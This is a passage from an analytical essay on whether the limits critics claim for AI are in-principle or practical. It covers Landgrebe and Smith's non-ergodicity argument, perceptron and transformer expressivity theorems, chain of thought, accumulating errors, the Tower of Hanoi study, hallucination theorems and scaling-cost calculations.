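Landgrebe and Smith say that this simple example does not generalise to real complex systems, which they say lack recurrent patterns. Peters and Adamou's method does work only for a certain class of processes. But if the problem is a lack of patterns, then non-ergodicity is not what prevents learning, and Landgrebe and Smith have to show that human behaviour lacks the patterns a learner would need. It has some of them, since they accept that language models capture mostly correct syntax.

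### Non-ergodic data and changing data

Landgrebe and Smith also treat non-ergodicity as if it implied a change of distribution. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin and tosses it forever. The average across many draws is 50% heads, but no single sequence of tosses settles at that average, so the process is non-ergodic by their own definition. Yet the distribution of sequences never changes, and it is easy to learn which coin was drawn. If ten tosses give nine heads and one tail, the first coin is 9⁸, or about 43 million, times likelier than the other.

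A reader works out a text's subject from the first few lines and expects the rest to keep to it. Dębowski's *A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture* (2013) connects the predictability of long texts with the questions of whether language is non-ergodic and which ergodic parts it might divide into. He studies these questions with universal codes, compression methods that adapt to whatever source they are applied to. Learning theory also goes beyond fixed distributions. Hanneke's *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (2017) concerns learning under general random processes.

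A change of distribution can cause failure, as it did for Skalse's network that learned to copy only odd numbers. But Landgrebe and Smith show only that good results in training give "no guarantee" of good results later. People often succeed without a guarantee, and a program might too. To prove that success is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that every learner fails when its surroundings change the way human surroundings do.

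Landgrebe and Smith make a testable prediction that machines will not cope with token sequences absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false. Likely passages are far too numerous to store, as Skalse's lookup table showed, so almost any long passage that a user types is absent from the training text, and language models answer many such passages sensibly. Landgrebe and Smith probably mean sequences that are new in some deeper way, which they would have to define before anyone could test the prediction.

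### The brain as an existence proof

The usual reply to a claim that AGI is impossible is that brains are physical, computers can simulate physical processes, and so an artificial mind must be possible. Aaronson, for example, suggested that a computer could, if nothing else, produce a fast-thinking Einstein by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. He was assuming the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking is a form of computation. Nobody knows the detailed structure of Einstein's brain, but Aaronson considered this irrelevant because he was arguing only that such a machine could exist. He did not expect AGI to come from copying brains.

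If the assumption is right, some finite program on some finite computer would have Einstein's abilities, so computers in general face no in-principle limit. As with rerunning evolution, this doesn't show that training a text predictor would produce those abilities. Pinker replied that nobody was reverse-engineering Einstein's brain, and that the current approach would be to train a network on billions of physics problems and hope it absorbed the statistical patterns. He was right that the methods differ, but this doesn't affect Aaronson's claim about what is possible.

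The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle offers a physical reason to accept Aaronson's assumption. According to the older Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, can compute anything that a person could compute by following mechanical rules. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch extended this idea to physics, proposing that a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Ordinary computers cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems, so Deutsch described a universal quantum computer that could. If the principle is true and a brain is a finite physical system, a computer can simulate a brain.

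Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They are right, and anyone who relies on it should acknowledge this. But they do not claim that the brain violates the principle. They describe themselves as strict materialists and say they do not regard a complex system's dynamics as uncomputable once those dynamics are known.

Their main objection is that nobody could find out what to simulate. The simulation would need the equation governing roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, their exact starting state, and a description of the surroundings the brain exchanges energy and information with. Even with all that, an ordinary computer might have to store 2 to the power of 10²⁶ numbers to represent the quantum state, if each particle had only two possible states. A quantum computer would need about 10²⁶ components. Both figures are finite but far too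 large to be feasible, so an exact copy faces a practical limit.

A useful simulation may need far less detail. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university who reviewed the 2022 book, cites the physicist Frank Wilczek's example of a balloonist in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). The balloonist would gain nothing by tracking every atom of gas in the balloon. Brains seem similar in some respects. A mild fever alters the motion of nearly every molecule in the head, yet the patient can usually still reason. But Landgrebe and Smith point out that a small amount of a psychoactive drug can badly disturb thinking. Some details must therefore matter, and nobody has a complete list of them.

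The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows how much a partial description may leave out. Biologists have mapped all the connections between its only 302 neurons, but the Astral Codex Ten reviewer noted in 2023 that nobody could yet model its behaviour. A wiring diagram does not give the strength of each connection or what each cell does with its signals. This is good evidence that copying a brain would be very hard, but much weaker evidence about learning, which does not start from a copy.

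Landgrebe and Smith add that an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. This is true, but Einstein could not predict his environment either, and a simulation of him would need only the abilities he had.

### What a network can represent

Another argument for the possibility of AGI comes from the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko published a version in 1989, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any margin of error, however small, there is a network with a single hidden layer (one layer between input and output) whose output stays within that margin of the function's value for every input in the set. Each hidden unit applies the same simple function, which can be almost any continuous curve that is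 not a polynomial.

If intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network can represent it to any accuracy, but the theorem puts no useful bound on the network's size. One crude way to approximate a function is to divide its inputs into small cells and treat the output as constant within each. Suppose every input lies between 0 and 1, and the output never changes by more than the largest change in any input. To keep the error within 0.01, the cells can be no wider than 0.02, which takes 50 cells for one input, 2,500 for two and nearly 10¹⁷ for ten. Functions with more structure need far fewer pieces, but the theorem does not show whether human behaviour has that structure.

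Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorem also does not guarantee that training will find the right parameters. In the puzzle of the lamp and the secret group of switches, for example, a network with about a hundred hidden units can represent the right answer, but the usual gradual training does not find suitable parameters in a reasonable time. The simulated Einstein and the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle leave the same gap, because a program can exist even if no training procedure leads to it.

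Landgrebe and Smith also object that the theorem covers only fixed functions on bounded sets, whereas the world keeps changing. This objection is weaker, because a fixed function can suit a changing world if its input includes enough recent history. For the two coins in the bag, the rule "bet on whichever side has come up more often" never changes, yet it works with either coin. Intelligence might be a much larger rule of this kind, though the theorem does not show that it is.

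### How people manage

If non-ergodic surroundings make learning impossible, people should fail in them too. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. They do not think people respond this way by modelling the processes mathematically.

This reply exempts people from the argument but weakens the case against machines. If a person can deal with a complex environment without an adequate model of it, such a model is not necessary. A computer does need an algorithm, but the algorithm does not have to be a model of its surroundings. The Watt governor, for example, keeps a steam engine at a steady speed without forecasting the load, using spinning weights that respond to changes in speed.

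The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, also uses the governor and points out that it is a logic system by Landgrebe and Smith's standards. He also doubts that people manage complex systems as well as the argument requires. Nobody can predict whether it will rain on a given street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so people pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion. Most investors fail to beat the stock market. People do not cope with such systems if coping means doing as well as someone with accurate models would, and if it only means getting by with rules of thumb, a computer can follow those too.

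Landgrebe and Smith can still argue that the brain is too complex to model. Simon grants for the sake of argument that brains may be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in their state can grow into large ones. If such differences doubled every second, forecasting one minute further ahead would require measurements about a billion billion (2⁶⁰) times more precise. Nobody could then predict every choice a particular person will make.

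Building a mind of the same general kind is a different task. A meteorologist can simulate a realistic hurricane without being able to say which houses a real one will hit. Simon also compares AI with the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that could not reproduce every nuance of a human drummer's timing but that musicians still used to make real music. The comparison shows that an artificial mind need not be an exact copy of a human one, but it doesn't show that anyone can build one.

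### Which kind of limit this is

Landgrebe and Smith say in their book that a solution does not exist "for a priori reasons of mathematics", and they claim in their 2026 paper that no machine will ever achieve AGI. These claims are hard to reconcile with their statement near the end of the paper that simulability in principle is compatible with the "in-practice unobtainability of relevant models".

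If computation is the resource, they have conceded that a finite amount might be enough, since someone who had the right model could run it. They think people cannot obtain that model, but they do not establish either an in-principle or a practical limit on obtaining it. For an in-principle limit, they would have to prove that no finite amount of data, measurement or research could ever produce an adequate model. For a practical limit, they would have to estimate how much of these a model requires and compare that with what people could obtain by some date. Their count of 10²⁶ particles is relevant only to a particle-by-particle copy, which few AI researchers are trying to make.

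Rapaport had reached a similar conclusion about the book three years earlier. He distinguished the claim that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems (the "Epistemic Cannot") from the claim that no mathematics ever could (the "Logical Cannot"). In his view, Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but offer evidence only for the first. They repeatedly refer to "known" types of model and "existing" mathematics, which leaves room for new ones. They say that future discoveries would have to go further than the invention of calculus and that leading figures have ruled them out, citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport objects that this is an appeal to authority, and that physicists before Newton and Leibniz could have said the same about calculus.

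Landgrebe and Smith use the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility, but they have no comparable argument about models of the mind. Suppose a program could always correctly predict whether any given program will eventually stop. Someone could then write a second program that gets this prediction about itself and does the opposite. The prediction would be wrong, so no such predictor can exist. This proof rules out every possible predictor, including those that nobody has invented.

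Rapaport also complains that Landgrebe and Smith demand perfection. They want self-driving cars, for instance, to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, although human drivers fall far short of that. Landgrebe and Smith deny that their argument depends on perfect emulation, and the definition Simon quotes from the book supports them, because it counts a model as adequate if its errors do not matter for the purpose at hand. But this definition makes their conclusion harder to defend, because a partial model might be good enough to perform about as well as people do, and only experiments can show whether it is.

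Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to saying that a ladder is the only way to reach the Moon and that no ladder can be long enough, when a rocket would do. He thinks they have shown, at best, that statistical learning by neural networks will not be enough by itself. He would combine it with explicit reasoning about common sense, though he does not have a working alternative. Even the narrower conclusion needs more support than they give it, because some non-ergodic data can be learned. In the grades of impossibility set out earlier, modelling a mind is a problem that nobody has yet worked out, so their claim that it will never be done is a forecast about research.

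### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A separate argument starts from a real proof of impossibility. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system F (a set of axioms and mechanical rules of proof) that can express enough arithmetic has a sentence G that it cannot prove. G amounts to the statement that F does not prove G, so G is true if F is consistent. The philosopher John Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989 argued that people can see that G is true for any such F, and concluded that no formal system, and therefore no computer, can match the human mind.

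Simon calls the premise that people can always do this "problematic". The standard reply is that people can show only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can usually prove that as well. To show that G itself is true, a person would have to know that F is consistent. If F were a complete description of that person's own mathematical reasoning, it would be far too complicated to check, and it might be inconsistent, because people make mistakes. Computers can also make mistakes in this sense. A language model runs on exact arithmetic, but it can produce sentences that contradict one another.

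Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their conclusion would apply to every computer program, whether someone wrote its rules by hand or trained it on text. Neither adding parameters nor switching to hand-written rules would overcome the limit, so the argument gives no reason to prefer another kind of program to a larger network.

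## Checking whether a limit belongs to one design

Some impossibility proofs, unlike the argument from Gödel's theorem, apply to only one design. Such a proof can be sound, but a critic who relies on it must show that the limit also holds for later designs. A reader can check this by finding the smallest change that removes the limit, then asking whether the critic's claim covered the changed system. For the person with only ten-pence pieces, the smallest change was adding one five-pence piece.

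### A single layer of votes

The classic case is the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) describe it as a machine that runs many small tests, each of which looks at part of a picture and returns 0 or 1. The machine multiplies each result by a weight, adds the products, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes the weights and the threshold but not the tests.

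In the simplest case there are two tests, which just report two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Suppose the machine has to compute exclusive-or, which means answering yes when exactly one input is 1. Its weights w₁ and w₂ and its threshold θ would have to satisfy four inequalities:

- Neither input is 1, so the answer is no: 0 ≤ θ
- Only x₁ is 1, so the answer is yes: w₁ > θ
- Only x₂ is 1, so the answer is yes: w₂ > θ
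- Both inputs are 1, so the answer is no: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Because θ is not negative, 2θ ≥ θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last line. No weights will work, regardless of training time or numerical precision, so this is an in-principle limit.

Adding one layer removes this limit. One hidden unit outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, which means that at least one input is 1. Another outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, which means that both inputs are 1. Otherwise, each outputs 0. The output unit subtracts the second value from the first and outputs 1 if the difference exceeds 0.5. The difference is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

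The same method can determine whether an odd number of 100 inputs are 1. It takes 100 hidden units, where unit k outputs 1 if at least k inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, and an output unit that alternately adds and subtracts their outputs.

Minsky and Papert proved that if each test covers only a region of limited diameter, no perceptron can tell whether a figure in a picture is all in one piece. Their proof uses four figures that differ only at their ends. An example with three long horizontal bars shows how it works. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. If both links go up, the bottom bar is loose, and if both go down, the top bar is. The figure is in one piece only if one link goes up and the other goes down.

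The right answer is therefore the exclusive-or of the two ends. No single test covers both ends, so the total is a contribution from the left end plus one from the right end plus a constant. The four inequalities again show that such a total cannot give the right answer in every case, however many tests of the same diameter are added.

Minsky and Papert also found practical limits. They granted that a perceptron with enough tests could in principle compute anything, but said it would need an astronomically large number of them. On a 100-by-100 grid, some of the tests for connectedness would each have to look at many hundreds of points. They were also unimpressed by the theorem that training eventually finds the right weights if they exist, since trying every possible setting would find them too. Skalse's lookup table has the same weakness, because it also succeeds "eventually".

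None of this covers networks with a trained hidden layer. The book's introduction lists the Gamba perceptron, in which each test is itself a weighted vote over the whole picture. The network for 100 inputs described above is a Gamba perceptron, so the book already included the smallest change that removes the limit.

Minsky and Papert had an opinion about machines with several layers but no proof. In 1969 they wrote that their "intuitive judgment" was that extending perceptrons to several layers would be sterile, and they called confirming or rejecting this an important research problem. In a 1971 report for funding agencies, they said that almost nothing was known about Gamba machines, but that they believed these could do little more than a simple perceptron. In 1988 they added a chapter predicting that networks trained by gradient descent would fail to scale up. That prediction was wrong,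 since today's language models are many-layered networks trained by gradient descent, though the theorems still hold.

Papert (1988) wrote in *One AI or Many?* that many readers had taken *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks were finished, when it had shown much less. He admitted some hostility, because he and Minsky thought money and effort were going into misleading applications, but said more than half the book reported things that perceptrons could do.

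Papert thought it more useful to ask which tasks a machine learns easily than whether the machine is good. His example was a network with a hidden layer that had recently learned exclusive-or, but only after 2,232 repetitions of a training cycle. An enthusiast could point out that a single layer could never learn this function, and a sceptic that the network had learned it very slowly. Both would be right, because the extra layer had removed an in-principle limit but left a practical question about how much training was needed, which a single tiny experiment could not settle.

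### A fixed number of layers

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates every position in the text at once, using attention, a mechanism that lets a position gather information from earlier ones. Processing positions in parallel makes transformers fast to train on large amounts of text. It also means that GPT-3, which had 96 layers, processed its input in 96 rounds before producing the next token, whether the input was ten tokens long or a thousand.

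Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a threshold circuit of constant depth can compute anything that a transformer computes when it answers at once. The proof assumes that the transformer's internal numbers have a length in bits proportional to log n, where n is the number of input tokens. A threshold circuit consists of layers of gates, and each gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow as a fixed power of n, but the number of layers is fixed. Complexity theorists call the problems that these circuits can solve TC⁰. Each gate is a simple perceptron, so a transformer answering at once can compute only what a fixed number of perceptron layers can.

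Tracking a shuffle is probably too hard for such a stack. Suppose five different cups stand in a row, and the task is to give their final order after a list of n swaps, such as "first and fourth". A person can do this by updating the order after each swap, remembering only which of the 120 possible orders is the current one. This procedure is an example of a finite-state machine, which reads its input one item at a time and remembers only which of finitely many states it is in. A transformer that answers immediately cannot imitate all such machines on inputs of every length, unless two classes of problems that theorists believe are different turn out to be the same.

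That condition matters because nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The "cannot" in these results is therefore very likely true but unproved, like one that depends on P ≠ NP.

The result also concerns inputs of unlimited length. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may solve the same problems easily when n is small. In the cup example, two neighbouring swaps combine into a single rearrangement, and so do two neighbouring rearrangements. A network that combines all the neighbouring pairs at the same time halves the list in each round, so a thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. If each round takes a few layers, a network about as deep as GPT-3 could in principle handle a million swaps.

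Adding layers, as engineers usually do when they enlarge a model, therefore raises the limit very quickly. The theorem describes a limit on scaling only if "scaling" excludes adding depth. More width, data and training will not remove the limit while depth is fixed, but in this example there is no limit if depth can grow with the input.

### Writing out the steps

A second remedy, which needs no extra layers, is to let the model write intermediate steps before it answers, a practice known as chain of thought. The 2022 theorem covers a transformer that reads its input and answers directly, and Merrill and Sabharwal said that a model that uses its own previous output would fall outside it. For the cups, such a model would write the order after each swap. Each new line depends only on the previous line and one more swap, so a shallow network can easily look up the result.

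A year later, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that the amount this adds depends on how the permitted number of steps grows with n.

| Steps written before answering | What the transformer can compute | Rough number of steps when n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | 0 |
| In proportion to log n | Little more, if anything | 10 |
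| In proportion to n | The order of the cups, and whatever else a finite-state machine can track | 1,000 |
| In proportion to n² | Whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets | 1 million |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time | 1 billion for n³ |

The proof of the last line shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. At each step, the transformer writes down which symbol the machine wrote, which way it moved and what state it entered. To find the symbol the machine is now reading, the transformer adds up the moves to get the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what it wrote. The text the transformer has written serves as the memory that its layers lack. The construction uses slightly idealised attention and a small change to how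 the network rescales its numbers. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that with no bound on the number of steps, even transformers with standard attention can imitate any Turing machine.

Another way to get more sequential steps is to run the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, so the intermediate results don't have to become words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such looped transformers can match chain of thought on any deterministic computation in the same number of rounds. When the number of rounds grows only as log n, looped transformers can do strictly more than chain of thought.

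Each of these changes is small. A critic is probably right to say that a language model cannot follow an arbitrarily long shuffle without writing anything down. But the same theorem does not support the claim that transformers cannot do it, let alone that neural networks cannot. Models that reason at length before answering have been in wide use since 2024.

### What the steps cost

Each step takes computation, and later steps take more, because a transformer refers back to every earlier token each time it produces a new one. The total work therefore grows roughly with the square of the length, and a chain of a million tokens involves about half a trillion such references in every layer. Models can also take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called the context window. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example, which a method that needs n² steps would fill when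 n is only about 500. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves think that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is likely to be intractable in practice.

Some problems need long chains of thought. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved lower bounds on the number of steps needed for a range of problems, and these bounds are close to the best possible. They studied an idealised transformer that attends only to the highest-scoring positions, so the exact figures may not carry over to real models. Problems outside polynomial time also still take many steps, because writing out a search does not shorten it.

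Training is a separate difficulty. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that suitable parameters exist, as the universal approximation theorem does for other functions, but they warn that a model may not learn to use its steps well. As evidence of this difficulty, Amiri and colleagues mention experiments in which transformers seem to need written steps to multiply or to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, although both tasks lie within TC⁰.

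In the 2022 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal also suggested, more speculatively, that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits, and that this might be an inherent weakness of scaling. Chain of thought supports the first suggestion because it works by giving up parallelism. A model can train on a million tokens of existing text in parallel, but it has to write its own reasoning one token after another. The second suggestion is less convincing now that developers routinely accept this trade-off. Sequential reasoning still takes extra time and computation, which is a practical limit.

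### Errors that accumulate

LeCun's argument about accumulating errors concerns the same process of writing one token after another. If each step has a probability e of going wrong, and the whole answer fails as soon as one step does, the probability of getting through n steps is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step, a task of 1,000 steps succeeds about 0.004% of the time, or once in 23,000 attempts. Reducing the error rate helps, but at any fixed rate above zero, the probability of success falls towards zero as tasks get longer, which is why this looks like an in-principle limit.

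The formula assumes that errors are independent and, more importantly, that no error can be undone. If the model, or something checking it, catches and repairs a fraction r of the errors, the effective error rate is e(1 − r). The 1,000-step task then succeeds only 0.7% of the time if r is 50%, but 37% if r is 90% and about 90% if r is 99%.

A model that produces tokens in order can still correct its mistakes. After writing a wrong line, it can write that the line is wrong and replace it, and a model that writes software can run the program and read the error message. People also make mistakes in long calculations and finish them by checking, so an argument that left out correction would wrongly imply that people can't complete such calculations. Many tokens also have little effect on whether the result is correct. For example, an awkward word in a proof does not make the proof false.

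If the repair rate r stays fixed, the chance of success still falls as tasks get longer. With r at 99%, it is back to 0.004% for a task of 100,000 steps. Longer tasks need better checking, but the amount of checking grows slowly. If each round of checks catches 90% of the remaining errors, five rounds reduce a 1% error rate to one in ten million, and a task of a million steps then succeeds about 90% of the time. Each tenfold increase in length requires one more round to keep the same success rate.

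That estimate assumes that the rounds miss different errors, which is often doubtful. A model that misinterprets a question may do so in the same way each time it checks, so the second round catches nothing new. An outside check works better because it does not rely on the model's interpretation. The AI run that translated a 500,000-line program had outside checks, since compilers and tests catch many software errors. If each line had carried a 1% chance of an error that nobody could repair, the chance of a correct translation would have been about one in 10²¹⁸².

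LeCun's argument is therefore strongest for long tasks with no reliable way to tell whether a step was right, such as planning a company's strategy over ten years. Even there, the obstacle is the lack of a check, which would also hinder systems that don't produce their plans token by token.

### The Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested whether models that write out their reasoning escape the limits of models that don't. They used four kinds of puzzle whose size they could increase one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and taking people across a river in a small boat.

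Shojaee and colleagues compared pairs of closely related models, such as DeepSeek's R1, which reasons at length, and V3, which does not. On the easiest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium size, the reasoning models were more accurate. On the largest, the accuracy of both fell to zero. The researchers concluded that the reasoning models delayed the collapse but still met "the same fundamental limitations" as the others.

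Marcus reports in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that Anthropic's Claude solved fewer than 80% of Tower of Hanoi puzzles with seven discs and almost none with eight, and that OpenAI's o3-mini did no better. He found this embarrassing because programs have solved the puzzle since 1957 and first-year students routinely write such programs. Mirzadeh told him that it had not helped when the team gave the models the algorithm, so that they only had to follow it.

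Independent slips alone do not explain the drop in the previous case. Solving the puzzle with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven discs and 255 for eight. Because the task is roughly twice as long, a model that made independent slips and completed 70% of the seven-disc puzzles should complete about 49% of the eight-disc ones, but the actual rate fell to almost nothing.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, offered several explanations for the models' failures. One is that the models reached their output limit, or stopped early to avoid exceeding it. Another is that some of the river puzzles have no solution. With six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, nobody can get everyone across under the rules, so the scoring program marked models wrong for not solving an impossible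 puzzle. The reply also objected to measuring difficulty by the number of moves. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but each follows from a simple rule, while some river crossings take only 11 moves but require a search to solve.

The objection that some puzzles are impossible is decisive only for those puzzles. The objection about output length explains failures only on the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. If a model uses ten tokens per move and can write 64,000 tokens, it has room for the 4,095 moves that 12 discs require but not for the 8,191 that 13 require. Eight discs take about 2,550 tokens, well within the limit, though a model that works through the moves several times before answering will need more.

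The reply therefore does not rebut all of the evidence. In early 2025, leading models could not reliably carry out a simple procedure for a few hundred steps, even when given the procedure. That is a real weakness, and it fits Marcus's long-standing complaint that networks often fail on problems unlike their training examples.

But calling this failure "fundamental" overstates it. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi depends only on the current position and a short rule, so a model can write out the position after every move, as it would with the cups. The theorems on chain of thought give no reason to expect a collapse at eight discs or any other number. The failure must come from what these models had learned or how they used their steps, and an experiment on a few models cannot show that every larger or better trained model would fail too. Two readers who commented on Marcus's article reported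 correct solutions from chatbots, one with eight discs and one with nine. Single successes are weak evidence of reliability, but they show that eight discs was not a barrier for all such models.

Letting the model write a program is the smallest change that removes the problem. Half a dozen lines of code can solve the puzzle for any number of discs. The program moves all but the largest disc out of the way, moves the largest, then moves the others on top of it. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* recommends tests that accept such answers, to separate understanding an algorithm from carrying it out step by step. As with multiplying long numbers, whether a program should count depends on whether the critic's claim was about the model alone or about a system that can run code.

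Marcus also acknowledged the objection that many people fail with eight discs. He answered that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of computers, so it should not make mistakes just because people do. That is a reasonable goal, but a higher one than matching people at most cognitive tasks. He also limited his conclusion to one design, writing that other kinds of deep learning might eventually thrive, especially those that work better with symbols. The experiment gives some support to his view that language models of that period needed outside tools for such work, but much less to his conclusion that their chances of reaching AGI were "truly remote".

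### Whether language models must state falsehoods

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. Several theorems seem to show that they always will.

In 2024 Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli published a proof that works like the one for the halting problem. Suppose someone makes a numbered list of all the language models of some kind and another of all possible questions. They can then define an imaginary world in which the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about infinitely many questions. Model 5, for example, is wrong about question 5 and every later one. Larger models of that kind do not help, because they are already on the list.

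The proof counts any output other than the right answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". If abstaining does not count as a falsehood, the smallest change that avoids the limit is to let the model abstain. A program that looks up each question in a reliable database and says "I don't know" when it finds nothing will never state a falsehood, even in a world designed to defeat it. The proof also applies to any list of computer programs that always answer, so it gives no reason to prefer another design to a language model. It constructs a world specifically to contradict the models, much as the proof of the Ingenia theorem relies on sources that need not resemble human behaviour.

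Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a more realistic result in the same year, about facts that follow no pattern, such as strangers' birthdays. Suppose a training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once. By a standard statistical estimate, about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays the text never gave. A calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match the real frequencies, will therefore produce statements about such people around 20% of the time. Their birthdays can't be inferred from the text, so nearly all of those statements will be false.

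This is a real reason why a pure text predictor invents facts, and enlarging the model does not remove it, because the missing birthdays are not in the data. More data can reduce the rate if it repeats the rare facts. But the theorem assumes a model that makes statements in the same proportions as its source, and later training can change those proportions. Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues made this point themselves in 2025, and blamed part of the problem on tests that give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer. On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining scores nothing. If a wrong answer lost nine points, guessing would score better than abstaining only when the guess had more than a 90% chance of being right.

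A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors but is useless. A critic can fairly ask how many questions a model can answer while keeping its errors below some rate, but none of these theorems gives a general answer. The number depends on how well the model can separate questions it would answer correctly from those it would get wrong, which researchers have to measure.

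## Calculating the cost of a practical limit

A claim that scaling costs too much can be checked by calculating when it would become affordable. The calculation requires a measurable goal, a formula for how the required resources grow as the goal gets harder, the price of those resources, and the rate at which that price falls. Modest changes to the formula or the rate can shift the resulting date by decades.

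### From an exponent to a date

In the scaling law given earlier, the avoidable part of a model's prediction error is proportional to C^(−α), where C is the computation spent on training. To divide that error by k, a developer has to multiply the computation by

k^(1/α)

Critics usually quote an exponent of 0.05 for computation, which comes from the 2020 study by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues. With that exponent, halving the error takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computation.

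A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours on H100 chips, each of which does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million, and it would use roughly 100 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A run a million times larger would cost about $140 trillion, more than the world's annual economic output, and would use about three times the world's annual electricity supply.

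That is the price with present methods. If algorithmic progress divides the necessary computation by g every year, a developer who never buys another chip will reach the goal after

t = ln k / (α ln g) years

Ho and colleagues estimated g at about six in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). At that value, halving the error takes 7.7 years. Other plausible values of g give quite different dates.

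| Exponent α | Computation needed to halve the error | Years if g = 2 | Years if g = 3 | Years if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000,000 times | 20 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| 0.10 | 1,000 times | 10 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| 0.15 | 100 times | 6.7 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

The estimate of 7.7 years combines two figures based on different measures of performance. Ho and colleagues measured the computation a model needs to reach a given score on tests of ability, whereas α describes prediction error. Studies of prediction error have found efficiency gains closer to threefold a year, which would raise the estimate to nearly 13 years.

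The exponent is questionable too, but correcting it reduces the computation needed. The curves in the 2020 study have no floor, so 0.05 describes the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove. The curve in DeepMind's 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla has a floor of 1.69, in units based on natural logarithms. Chinchilla's loss was about 1.94, which left 0.25 to remove. If a developer enlarges the model and its data together, that curve implies an exponent of about 0.15 for the avoidable part. Halving that part would take around 100 times the computation and cost $14 billion, a ten-thousandth of the cost implied by the curve without a floor.

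### Coveney and Succi's wall

*The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) compares language models with the methods that scientists use for simulations. The error of a Monte Carlo simulation, which works by random sampling, falls with an exponent of 1/2, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times the resources, which scientists already find demanding. For language models, Coveney and Succi round the 2020 exponents of 0.075 for parameters and 0.095 for data up to a generous 0.1. Reducing the error tenfold then takes 10¹⁰ times the resources. With the exponent of 0.05 for computation, it takes 10²⁰ times the computing power. Coveney and Succi conclude that making language models reliable enough for science is "intractable by any reasonable measure".

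Despite its title, Coveney and Succi's "The wall confronting large language models" describes a practical limit. They say that a wall in the formal sense would be a point where adding resources makes the error grow, and they accept that language models have not reached one. They think scaling is unsustainable because its exponents are too small, which means that the error falls very slowly as resources are added. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which cost customers 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o but brought no substantial gain in mathematics or science.

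The calculation treats the loss as a measure of unreliability, though Coveney and Succi themselves have doubts about this. They call the loss a "pseudo-metric" because a slightly wrong guess at the next word often does no harm, especially in reasoning that the model can revise. They also leave reasoning models out of their analysis.

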